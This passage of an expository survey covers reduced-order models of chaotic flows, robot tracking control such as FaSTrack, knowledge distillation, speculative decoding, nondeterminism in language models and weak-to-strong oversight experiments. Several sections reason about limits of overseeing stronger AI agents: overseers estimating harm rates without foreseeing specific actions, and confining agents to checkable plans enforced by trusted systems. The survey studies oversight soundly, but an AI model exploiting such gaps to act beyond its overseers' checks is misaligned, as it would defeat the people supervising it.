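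|---|---|---|
| None | Lost the organized jets and eddies | 0.229 |
| Either version, trained on one step | Became unstable | — |
| Deterministic, best window (about 24 days) | Stable but too smooth | 0.056 |
| Stochastic, best window | Realistic at large and small scales | 0.0037 |

The deterministic model had far too little energy at scales below about 25 km. Windows longer than 24 days made it even smoother, as the theorem suggests. The stochastic model improved with longer windows until its performance leveled off.

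Stochastic models still needed training windows of at least two days to remain stable, and deterministic ones needed at least four. Neither version has explicit memory, and Brolly's explanation is that the correction learns to make up for this when trained on longer windows.

The theorem may also explain why AI weather models that produce a single forecast, such as GraphCast and FourCastNet, tend to lose fine detail at long lead times. If a storm could be in any of several places, a blurred average of the possible maps has a lower expected squared error than any one sharp map. Newer systems such as GenCast produce a range of possible forecasts instead. Brolly did not test these weather models.

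### Good statistics after a short forecast

A deterministic model can sometimes reproduce the statistics without long training windows, so "essential" in Brolly's title is too strong as a general rule. In *Manifold-adapted radial basis functions for reduced-order modelling of chaotic flows*, Pérez Cuadrado, Cavallazzi and Pinelli (2026) build a model with neither memory nor randomness. It sums many bell-shaped functions, each centered on a recorded state, with weights fitted to the system's measured rates of change.

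They tested it on Lorenz-96, the ring of 40 variables, at two strengths of forcing. The *valid prediction time* is how long the forecast runs before its typical error reaches half the system's normal variation. The table gives it in Lyapunov times, alongside the best results other researchers had obtained from four types of neural network.

| Forcing | Variables kept | Pérez Cuadrado and colleagues | Best neural network |
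|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 of 40 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 40 of 40 | 0.83 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 35 of 40 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 40 of 40 | 0.94 | 2.36 |

The model lost the trajectory within one Lyapunov time in every case, but the share of time its energy spent below any given level was off by at most 9 percentage points. Dropping five combinations of variables, which carried only about 4 percent of the variance, roughly halved the time the forecast stayed accurate. Pérez Cuadrado and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of memory. The dropped variance was small, which may also be why a memoryless model still got the statistics right.

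As with Park and colleagues' networks, one-step accuracy predicted the statistics poorly. Some of the most accurate fits to the three-variable Lorenz system ended up circling only one of the attractor's two lobes. How densely the bell-shaped functions covered the data was a better predictor. No model failed this way if the test states were, on average, within 0.38 function widths of their ten nearest centers. Developers can check this before running a model, but they would have to find the threshold again for each system.

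The model also includes a safeguard that pushes the state back when it strays too far from the recorded data. Without this safeguard, the model left the attractor on Lorenz-96, so its good statistics depend on both the model and the safeguard.

Another approach is to model the statistics directly. Majda and Qi (2018), in *Strategies for Reduced-Order Models for Predicting the Statistical Responses and Uncertainty Quantification*, derive equations for the mean and variance of a turbulent flow and approximate the terms they can't compute. Their models used about 200 patterns to capture how the statistics of a system with 100,000 variables respond to a change in forcing.

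They warn that matching the statistics under present conditions is necessary for long-range forecasting but not sufficient. For example, three very different 40-variable chaotic models have the same long-run distribution. A reduced model could therefore match every present average and still respond wrongly when conditions change.

### Judging a model by shadowing

Sun, Bollt and Nishikawa (2010), in *Judging Model Reduction of Chaotic Systems via Optimal Shadowing Criteria*, propose a test that still compares trajectories. They ask whether the model has any trajectory that stays close to the recorded one, even if it starts from a slightly different state. The *optimal shadowing distance* is

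min over starting states of [ max over time of |model − recording| ]

Their example is the *logistic map*, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step. They made a 50-step recording, adding a little random noise at every step. A noise-free run from the recording's starting value, about 0.8724, stayed close to it for only about 10 steps, but another from about 0.8723 followed the entire recording. Comparing the first run directly with the recording would have made an essentially correct model look bad.

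They then used one logistic map to model the average of 1,000 connected, slightly different maps. The usual one-step error was the same for settings that were too high as for settings that were too low, but the shadowing distance differed between them. They consider this difference more reasonable because a higher setting increases the map's topological entropy, and so the variety of paths it can produce.

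Finding the right starting state requires the whole recording, so shadowing works for judging a model but not for forecasting. A model that shadows a system can also have the wrong statistics. For example, the logistic map has a perfect shadow for a system that always stays at 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but almost all other runs of the map wander between 0 and 1.

### Why good statistics don't warn of a rare event

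Suppose a panel breaks into unusually violent motion about once every 1,000 Lyapunov times. A model with perfect statistics would give the correct rate. But for any time beyond the prediction horizon, it would give a chance of about 0.1 percent per Lyapunov time, whether or not violent motion will occur then. Warning of a particular event requires recent measurements and is possible only within the horizon.

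The usual tests might not reveal that a model leaves out such events. If the violent motion takes up 0.1 percent of the time, a model that never produces it is off by only about 0.1 percentage points in the share of time spent below any given level, far less than the mismatches in the Lorenz-96 tests. Majda and Qi add that patterns with little variance on average can occasionally have strong effects on the dominant ones. A model that drops the low-variance patterns may therefore lose the cause of a rare event.

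A theorem could in principle rule out such gaps, but researchers usually show statistical accuracy by testing. Brolly's theorem describes which forecasts the energy score favors but doesn't guarantee that a trained network will produce them. Pérez Cuadrado and colleagues rely on tests of four systems. Testing accuracy on rare events also requires long records. If the violent episodes occur independently of each other, a record of 1,000 Lyapunov times has a 37 percent chance of containing none.

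This is an inference, but if the same holds for AI oversight, an overseer might correctly estimate how often a stronger AI agent takes harmful actions without knowing which actions will be harmful. The estimate could help a developer decide whether to deploy the agent. But to block a particular harmful action, the overseer would need information about it before the agent takes it.

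## Engineering practice: making the complex system follow the simple one

A small model of a chaotic system soon drifts from the system's trajectory unless new measurements keep correcting it. Robotics engineers can often reverse the roles, because they control the complex system. They plan a path with a simple model and use a controller to keep the machine within a proven maximum distance of that path. The controller corrects the machine's motion, rather than the model's estimate as in nudging.

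### A vehicle behind a moving point

Suppose a planner moves an imaginary point p along a straight track at up to 1 meter per second, in either direction. A controller sets the velocity of a real vehicle at position x to four times the gap between them:

dx/dt = 4(p − x)

If v is the point's velocity, the gap e = p − x obeys

de/dt = v − 4e

When the gap reaches 0.25 meters, the vehicle moves at 1 meter per second, the point's top speed. A vehicle that starts on the plan therefore never falls more than 0.25 meters behind it. If it starts 1 meter away, the gap shrinks to less than 0.27 meters within a second.

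This bound holds for any route and any length of run, so the planner can change the route at any moment. It only has to keep the point's distance from every obstacle more than 0.25 meters above the clearance the vehicle needs. Wind that pushes the vehicle at up to 0.2 meters per second raises the bound to 1.2/4 = 0.3 meters.

### Approximate simulation relations

Girard and Pappas turned this idea into a general method in *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations* (2006). An engineer designs a controller for the simple model, and an *interface* converts the controller's commands into commands for the complex system.

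*Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, by Fainekos, Girard and colleagues, defines an *approximate simulation relation* of precision δ as a set of pairs, each with one state of the simple model and one of the machine. In every pair, the two outputs differ by at most δ, and whatever the simple model does next, the machine has a response that keeps the two states in the set. The interface computes that response from the simple model's command and the two current states. For the vehicle, the set contains every pair with a gap of at most 0.25 meters, and the interface is 4(p − x).

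The machine must be able to imitate everything the simple model does, but the reverse need not be true.

To find such a relation, engineers look for a *simulation function* V of the two states. V must be at least as large as the gap between the outputs, and it must fall whenever it exceeds a level γ(|v|) that depends on the size of the simple model's command v. The gap then never exceeds V's starting value or γ at the largest command, whichever is larger. For the vehicle, V is the gap itself and γ(|v|) = |v|/4.

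Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, describe finding a simulation function for two arbitrary systems as a difficult open problem. For linear systems, Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems*, give a way to compute both the function and the interface. If x is now the machine's state and z the simple model's, the interface has the form

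u = Rv + Qz + K(x − Pz)

Here Pz is the machine state that matches z. The term with K pulls the machine toward that state, Qz keeps the machine moving with the simple model, and Rv passes on the simple model's command. In the vehicle example, R is 0. Setting it to 1 would add the point's velocity to the vehicle's and eliminate the lag. Most machines can't do this, because their inputs are forces, which take time to change a velocity.

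Fainekos and colleagues analyzed a robot that controls its acceleration and follows a point with a top speed of v_max. They prove that the robot stays within 2v_max of the point if it can accelerate hard enough. In their first example the top speed was 0.5, so the bound was 1 in a workspace of 100 by 60, and the robot needed a maximum acceleration of at least 0.5475. The bound is nearly exact for these settings, because their interface leaves the robot 0.99 behind the point on a long straight stretch at top speed.

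The robot had to visit three areas in order, then return to its starting area and stay there without entering two of the others again. Before planning, Fainekos and colleagues shrank every area the robot had to reach and enlarged every area it had to avoid, by slightly more than the margin. They prove that if the point completes this harder task, the robot completes the original one. The planner could therefore search over two position variables instead of the robot's four position and velocity variables.

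### When something pushes the machine

The original method assumes that nothing disturbs the machine. Kurtz and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow passageway and calculated a bound of 0.2258 on its distance from the plan. Without disturbances, the robot stayed within the bound and reached its goal. When they added a steady push, like a constant wind, it left the supposedly safe region and hit the walls several times.

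One of the theorem's assumptions no longer held, so its original bound did not apply. Kurtz and colleagues prove a new bound that adds a term for the largest possible disturbance. The new bound was 0.6767, three times the original. With this larger margin, the planner chose a more cautious path, and the robot reached the goal without a collision.

The analysis also covers sudden kicks, which can have any force but move the state by no more than a known amount. Their effects add up only if the next kick comes before the controller can remove the effect of the last one. In this example, kicks had to be at least 0.9 time units apart to avoid adding up. The test used one every 2.5 units, and the bound was 0.678.

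Later work extends the theory to harder cases. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosens the definition to allow a larger mismatch between the two models. *Control Systems with Model Hierarchies* (2026) combines simulation functions for a system's parts into one for the whole, at each of several levels of detail. Margins add up across levels, so if a machine stays within 0.2 of a medium-sized model that stays within 0.3 of a small one, the machine stays within 0.5 of the small one.

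### FaSTrack: the margin as a pursuit game

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), short for Fast and Safe Tracking, finds the best possible tracking controller and its worst-case error together. It treats tracking as a game in which the machine pursues the planned point, while the point and the wind move to make the error as large as possible. A real planner doesn't try to escape the machine, but this worst-case assumption gives a margin that is valid for every path.

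A vehicle following a point along a straight track shows how the game determines the tracking margin. Suppose the point can switch instantly between 1 meter per second forward and backward, while the vehicle can change its velocity by at most 2 meters per second every second. If the point keeps moving forward, the vehicle must eventually match its speed or keep falling behind. When the point then reverses, the vehicle takes one second to match its new velocity and moves 1 meter relative to the point in that time. If the vehicle was half a meter behind, it ends up half a meter past the point. Following more closely would increase the overshoot, so the smallest margin any controller can guarantee is 0.5 meters. In general, the margin is the square of the point's top speed divided by the vehicle's maximum acceleration, so doubling the top speed quadruples the margin.

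For real machines, a computer solves the game in advance. Let r be the machine's state relative to the plan. The program computes

V(r) = max over plan and wind of [ min over machine controls of ( max over time of the error ) ]

The smallest value of V is the tracking error bound, and the slopes of V give the control that keeps the machine within that bound. During operation, the machine looks up this control in a table and has to use it only when about to leave the bound. Whenever sensors detect an obstacle, the software widens the obstacle by the bound before passing it to the planner. Any fast planner works, even one whose model leaves out wind and inertia.

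Herbert and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) described by ten variables. The planning model used only the three coordinates of a point moving at up to 0.5 meters per second in each direction. With wind of up to 0.1 meters per second, the bound was 0.81 meters in each direction. The quadrotor stayed within it while flying around obstacles that it detected only at close range.

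In a longer paper, also called *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) simulated a five-variable model of a car following a plan made with a three-variable model. The bound on the tracking error was 0.065, and the error stayed below 0.05 under random disturbances. They also repeated the quadrotor test with somewhat different settings and the wind always blowing in the worst direction. The error stayed below the bound of about 0.9 meters.

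Solving the game takes far more computation than using the result. The car's table covered about 55 million combinations of its five variables and took 23 hours to compute, while looking up a control took about 2 milliseconds. A sixth variable with 40 possible values would raise the computing time to more than a month. Chen and colleagues describe five variables as this method's practical limit. They could handle the quadrotor only because its equations split into three separate parts of at most four variables each. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) uses a neural network for larger games. An approximate solution gives a proven margin only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

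Some machines can't keep up with their plans. If a vehicle's top speed is 1.1 meters per second, the planned point moves at 1 and the wind blows at 0.2, the gap between them can grow by 0.1 meters every second, so no fixed margin is safe. The 2021 version computes a margin that grows with time, which in this case would reach 1 meter after ten seconds. The engineer can also slow the planning model until a fixed margin exists.

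### Reduced models learned from data

These methods need equations for the machine, which engineers rarely have for soft robots or cloth. In *Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics* (2026), Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues instead learn a reduced model from recorded motion. The model has the mathematical form of a mechanical system, with its own mass, energy and friction. The controller computes forces for the reduced model, and a learned mapping converts them into forces on the real system.

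Friedl and colleagues prove that the tracking error in the reduced variables shrinks exponentially to a level set by the modeling errors. This holds only near the training data and if the system starts close enough to the desired motion. A second theorem gives the same result for the part of the full state that the reduced model can represent. They offer a conjecture for the whole system, because the controller ignores movement in the remaining directions. They expect this movement to stay small in many soft objects, which tend to settle by themselves.

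The first test used a simulated pendulum with three large motions and 12 small vibrations, and the team reduced this system to three variables. On circular paths unlike those in the training data, the controller tracked much better than a standard controller without a model. Most of the remaining error was in the vibrations. A version that also applied a simple correction to all 15 coordinates had the lowest error.

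The hardware test used a humanoid robot holding a plush monkey. A vision system tracked 351 points on the toy, and the reduced model had six variables. The robot brought the toy to rest in three chosen poses, but the paper's main text gives no numerical error for this test. The theorems don't cover the test because they assume the controller can push the system in every direction, and the robot had only three commands for six variables. The test is therefore evidence that the method can work on a real soft object, but it doesn't provide a margin by which a planner could widen obstacles. Pabon and colleagues' soft-robot controller used such margins, but only in simulation.

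*AURORA* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) used language-model agents to build reduced models and controllers for eight simulated systems with 42 to 79,841 variables. GPT-5 did best of the five language models compared, and seven of its eight designs met the requirements. On a 288-variable quadrotor, the tracking error was 16.2 percent with a conventional expert design and about 15.3 percent with the GPT-5 design. Part of the improvement may be because the agents' designs could adapt during operation, unlike the expert designs.

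### What the machine gives up

A machine under this kind of control does only what the simple model can express. The quadrotor's planner models only positions and speeds of up to 0.5 meters per second, so it cannot plan a flip or a fast dive, even if the quadrotor could do both safely. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar loss as *virtual underactuation*. Their pendulum had a motor for each of its 15 coordinates, but at any moment the reduced controller could use only combinations of three force patterns.

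The margin rules out some gaps and targets. The quadrotor's planner adds 0.81 meters to each side of an opening, so it treats any gap narrower than 1.62 meters as closed. In a second example, Fainekos and colleagues raised the top speed to 3, and the margin rose to 6. The planner shrinks target areas by the margin on each side, so any area less than 12 units wide would disappear. An engineer can recover narrow gaps and small targets by planning slower motion, but the task then takes longer.

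The guarantee also depends on the low-level controller running without faults, receiving accurate measurements and responding fast enough. The disturbances must stay within their assumed limits, and the detailed equations must describe the real machine. A FaSTrack proof applies to the ten-variable quadrotor model, so any difference between that model and a real quadrotor must fit within the allowance for disturbances.

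### Plans that an overseer can check

An AI developer could use a similar arrangement, although this comparison is an inference. An overseer could restrict a stronger agent to plans the overseer can state and check, instead of trying to predict everything the agent might do. Suppose a company's agent proposes to pay 12 listed invoices from one account. The overseer checks the list, and the payment system rejects any other transfer. But the company loses whatever the agent could have achieved through plans too complicated for the overseer to check.

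An important flaw in the comparison is that FaSTrack's game treats the plan and the wind as the opponents and assumes the machine always tracks the plan as closely as it can. An overseer worries mainly about the agent, which corresponds to the machine, so the agent can't serve as its own low-level controller. Something else the overseer trusts, such as the payment system, has to enforce the plan.

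Enforcement is straightforward for payments, because a transfer is either on the list or not. It is much harder for a task such as writing a fair summary of a negotiation, because it is hard to measure how far a text departs from a plan. As with the earlier error bounds, the guarantee covers only what the plan describes, so a drone that stays clear of every wall might still blow papers off a desk.

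## Measurements on neural networks: how closely small models reproduce large ones

Researchers have run a large neural network and a smaller one on the same inputs and counted how often the two agree, for several kinds of small model. For one family of networks, they can apply balanced truncation directly.

### Balanced truncation inside a network

*State-space models* are neural networks that update a state as they read a sequence. Each layer contains a linear system like the building model, except that its state changes in discrete steps. Nonlinear functions connect the layers. Each linear system has its own Hankel singular values, so an engineer can truncate it in the same way as the building model.

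*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* shrinks a network's layers during training. In most of its tests, the procedure attempts a reduction at four points in the first 10 percent of training. It keeps the directions with the largest Hankel values, enough to make up a chosen share of the total, such as 90 percent, and drops the rest. Training then continues with the smaller layers.

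The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10, an image-recognition test, for a six-layer network that began with 384 states per layer. Each figure is the average of the best three of five runs.

| States per layer | Cut during training | Trained at that size throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | No cut | 86.5% |
| 161 | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| 93 | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| 57 | 84.4% | 78.2% |

With about a quarter of its states, the network lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and trained 1.5 times as fast. On two other tasks, the number of states hardly affected accuracy, and cutting states gave no advantage over starting with fewer.

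The procedure's results depend on which directions it drops. In a digit-recognition test, the researchers cut a single layer from 256 states to 32. Dropping the directions with the smallest Hankel values did little harm, but dropping those with the largest caused damage that the remaining 90 percent of training did not repair. No theorem guarantees that a direction with a small value early in training will stay unimportant, but in the recorded runs the small values mostly stayed small.

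Immediately after a cut, the Enns–Glover bound limits the error in each layer's linear system. But that error then passes through nonlinear functions and later layers, which can enlarge it. If each of the five later layers can double a difference, an error of 0.1 from the first layer could reach 3.2 at the output. A bound for the whole network would need a limit on this growth at every layer. Training after the cut also changes each layer's linear system, so the bound doesn't apply to the finished network.

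### Similar scores, different answers

The accuracies above compare each network with the correct labels, so they don't show how often the two networks agree. If one network is right on 86.5 percent of images and another on 85.7 percent, the two could give the same answer on as many as 99.2 percent of the images or as few as 72.2 percent.

Agreement matters more in *knowledge distillation*, which trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. In 2021 Stanton and colleagues found that a large gap often remained even when the student had enough capacity to copy the teacher exactly. They identified difficult optimization as a key reason. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often students chose the same top answer as teachers of the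 same design. The rate was always below 100 percent, so a student's smaller size can't be the only cause of the gap.

In those tests, students with higher fidelity also gained more from distillation. But *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and performance in language models. Part of the disagreement may come from how fidelity was measured. The second paper compared the wording and meaning of whole responses, which can differ when two models reach the same answer by different reasoning. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that a student can also match its teacher's accuracy but differ in *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

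Recent results for language models use measures that are hard to compare. *EGAD* (2026) used another model, Gemini, to rate how similar in meaning a 760-million-parameter student's answers were to its teacher's. The student's rating was 76.5, well above the ratings of students trained by seven other methods, but this is not the share of its answers that were identical to the teacher's.

*ResOPD* (2026) had a student write solutions to math problems and measured the probability the teacher assigned to each *token*, a word or piece of a word. During training, the average negative logarithm of that probability fell from about 0.46 to 0.36, which means the typical probability (the geometric mean) rose from about 63 to 70 percent. A student could raise this probability by writing only phrases to which the teacher assigns high probability, so a high value doesn't show that the student can write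 everything the teacher might.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't treat a retained test score as the default evidence of success, and should also report losses that matter for the intended use. The paper cites work on how distillation affects calibration, privacy and the refusal of requests, among other properties.

### Drafts that a larger model checks

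*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model by having a small model that imperfectly imitates it draft several tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating a single token.

Suppose that the small model gives token x the probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x). The system accepts a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Averaged over the drafts, the acceptance rate is

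Σ q(x) min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The expected acceptance rate is one minus the *total variation distance* between the two models' predictions, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

When the system rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave less probability than the large model did, in proportion to p(x) − q(x). For example, suppose the small model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent, while the large model gives them 90 and 10 percent. The system accepts every "yes" and, on average, one "no" in three, which is 80 percent of drafts. It changes the remaining 20 percent to "yes". The output is then "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" 10 percent, which matches the large model's probabilities exactly.

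An average agreement rate is a poor measure of how long a small model can continue unaided. At an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the chance of ten accepted tokens in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, if the tokens are independent. For 100 tokens it is about two in ten billion. Acceptance is less uniform in real text. If the system accepted every token in half of all passages and 60 percent in the other half, the average would still be 80 percent, but the chance of ten in a row would be about 50 percent.

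The large model's check corrects the other cases, so apart from rounding errors, the finished text has the same probabilities as text the large model generates alone. As with nudging, the small model never gets far from the system it follows, because each new draft starts from corrected text. But this guarantee depends on the stronger model doing the check. By inference, it doesn't extend to weak-to-strong oversight, where the overseer is the weaker system and has no trusted copy of the stronger one to check against.

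### Models built for explanation

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, build imitations of them that people can understand. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the layers of a language model with *features*, units that are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. Their largest *replacement model* for an 18-layer network was easier to interpret than the original, but it was not small, with 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. At that rate, again assuming independence, it would match ten tokens in a row about once in a thousand tries.

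For a single prompt, the researchers add back an error term for each layer, which is the difference between what the original layer produced and what the features produced. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features explain the computation. If an important step lies in an error term, an explanation based on the features will miss it.

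### Averages calculated from the weights

All these comparisons require running the large model, and a thousand runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million runs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights rather than by running it. The group, which includes Christiano, works at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization.

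Their method, *cumulant propagation*, starts with the known distribution of the inputs, then estimates the means and covariances of the numbers inside the network layer by layer. More accurate versions add higher *cumulants*, which describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Majda and Qi's turbulence models also follow statistics instead of individual trajectories.

Running a network that is n units wide takes on the order of n² operations. Estimating its average output by sampling, with a typical error of ε, takes about 1/ε² runs, or n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest method takes on the order of n/ε² operations if ε is at most about 1/n. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between the layers. The error is averaged over random choices of the weights, so it could be larger for an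 individual network.

In tests on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, the method did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. These networks used a standard activation function that isn't a polynomial, so the method also works outside the theorem's conditions. The team also used the method to train a student to imitate a random teacher of a different width.

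The calculation gives an average over all inputs and doesn't predict the output for any particular one. Reducing the error to about 1/n takes roughly as much computation as running the network n times.

A larger limitation is that these networks were untrained. Training gives the weights a structure that a method designed for random weights doesn't account for. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents the result as an early step toward estimates for any trained network, and the accompanying summary says the extension will probably be much more difficult. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from the organization, says it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. Real inputs are another obstacle, because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. The organization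 expects to learn the distribution of inputs from samples, while still analyzing the network through its weights.

### Rounding errors and reworded prompts

A perfect copy of a language model may not reproduce its text, even with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token and so should in principle give the same text every time. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the computer is processing together.

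Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, using greedy decoding, produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team made the order of the arithmetic independent of the other requests being processed at the same time, all 1,000 answers were identical.

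Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49 and 100 percent of the outputs differed, depending on the model and test, usually because the two leading tokens were nearly tied. For one small model, the median gap between their scores was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and 5.9 at matched points in outputs that agreed. Once one token changes, every later token is predicted from a different text.

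Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processors and batch sizes. For a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, over 90 percent of the answers to a set of math problems diverged across these setups with 16-bit numbers (BF16), compared with 2.2 percent with 32-bit numbers. Accuracy with BF16 varied much less on those problems, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On a 30-problem competition test, the standard deviation was about 9 points, partly because each problem counts for 3.3 points.

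So two runs can differ in wording but lead to the same verdict. In Du and colleagues' tests, a three-billion-parameter model wrote identical programs in both formats for 26.2 percent of coding problems, but the programs' test results agreed for 97.6 percent. The verdict was less stable on grade-school math, where switching formats changed whether the same model's final answer was correct for 19 percent of the prompts. Predicting only the verdict would therefore be easier for a tracker on the coding problems than on the math.

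Rewording a prompt can cause similar changes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes models whose outputs change with a prompt's wording, template or minor spelling errors, even when its meaning stays the same. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined 32 rewrites that turned correct answers into incorrect ones. Of these, 28 did so in only one of four answer orders, and none did so in all four. Someone who tests only one order could therefore misjudge whether a rewrite is harmless.

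### Whether language models are chaotic

This sensitivity resembles chaos, but chaos also requires that arbitrarily small differences grow exponentially on average. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for such growth in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They slightly shifted the numbers that encode a prompt and compared the greedy outputs.

In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs at first chose the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted these jumps poorly, and the researchers write that they cannot make a robust overall estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent because tokens are discrete. They still interpret the sensitivity and the bounded, irregular motion as evidence of chaos. In one experiment, they limited the model to a window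 of recent tokens. For some intermediate window sizes, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed a token.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) avoids the problem of discrete tokens by changing the system. The loop feeds back the average of all the tokens' numerical codes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. The prompt stays fixed and the text doesn't accumulate. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop could settle into repetition or have positive exponents, depending on its settings.

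The difference affected how rounding errors grew. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. This is strong evidence of chaos in the modified loop. However, Jones states that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system.

*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.196 for a recurrent language model with 96 million parameters, which it describes as mildly chaotic. That figure doesn't describe how the texts of standard models diverge. According to Farid's *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured the exponent for token-by-token generation. In such generation, the state is the whole text so far, which keeps growing and never returns to an earlier value, so the usual long-run definitions of the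 exponent don't apply directly.

The measurements therefore show that ordinary text generation is sensitive, but they don't justify calling it strictly chaotic. The difference matters for forecasting. Suppose each token has a 0.1 percent chance of a near-tie close enough for rounding to decide. Half of all runs would then diverge within about 690 tokens. If rounding errors were ten times smaller, such ties would be about ten times rarer, and the halfway point would move to about 6,900 tokens. In a chaotic system, the same improvement would delay divergence by only a fixed amount.

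Near-ties don't fully explain the data either. Rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller in 32-bit numbers than in BF16. Under a simple model with near-ties as the only cause, the share of diverging answers in Yuan and colleagues' test should have fallen from 90 percent to about 0.004 percent, but it fell only to 2.2 percent. Perhaps some errors also grow inside the network before the first token changes.

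Aguiló could calculate the steel panel's prediction horizon from its Lyapunov exponent. Without a comparable number for a language model, a developer would have to measure, for each kind of task, how long forecasts of the model's behavior stay accurate.

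## Experiments with weak overseers of stronger AI models

The comparisons so far measured how well one model matches another, but neither model supervised the other. In oversight experiments, a weak model trains a stronger one, judges its answers, or predicts what it will do. People often conflate these tasks, but only prediction is tracking in the strict sense, because success means matching the stronger model's output. Training is meant to make the stronger model better than the supervision it receives, and judging requires only a correct verdict. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence about the others.

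### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The usual design for the training task comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to stand in for people and large models to stand in for future AI systems. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. A much larger model, the student, learned from those labels. Another copy of the large model learned from correct labels, which showed how well it could do with good supervision. The *performance gap recovered* is

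(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
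|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on unlabeled examples, though a large gap remained |

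Developers use predictions of people's preferences to train chatbots, so the poorest result came on the task closest to real oversight.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the supervisors' errors. Larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues connect this to distillation, where models also have trouble imitating each other exactly, although here the imperfect imitation helps.

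"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also warns that its experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future AI may know how people judge things, and so may find human mistakes easier to copy than the large models found the mistakes of their weak supervisors. The large models had also read human text that showed human-level performance on these tasks, so abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out.

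### Why a student can do better than its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Each term is a squared difference averaged over all inputs, and the disagreement is between the trained student and its supervisor. The theorem assumes that the student picks the function closest to the supervisor's labels from a set that is convex and contains the correct function. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The functions a network can compute when only its last linear layer is adjusted form a convex set.

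In the proof, the student's function is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor's function. The angle at that point between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student toward the truth would also bring it closer to the supervisor. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

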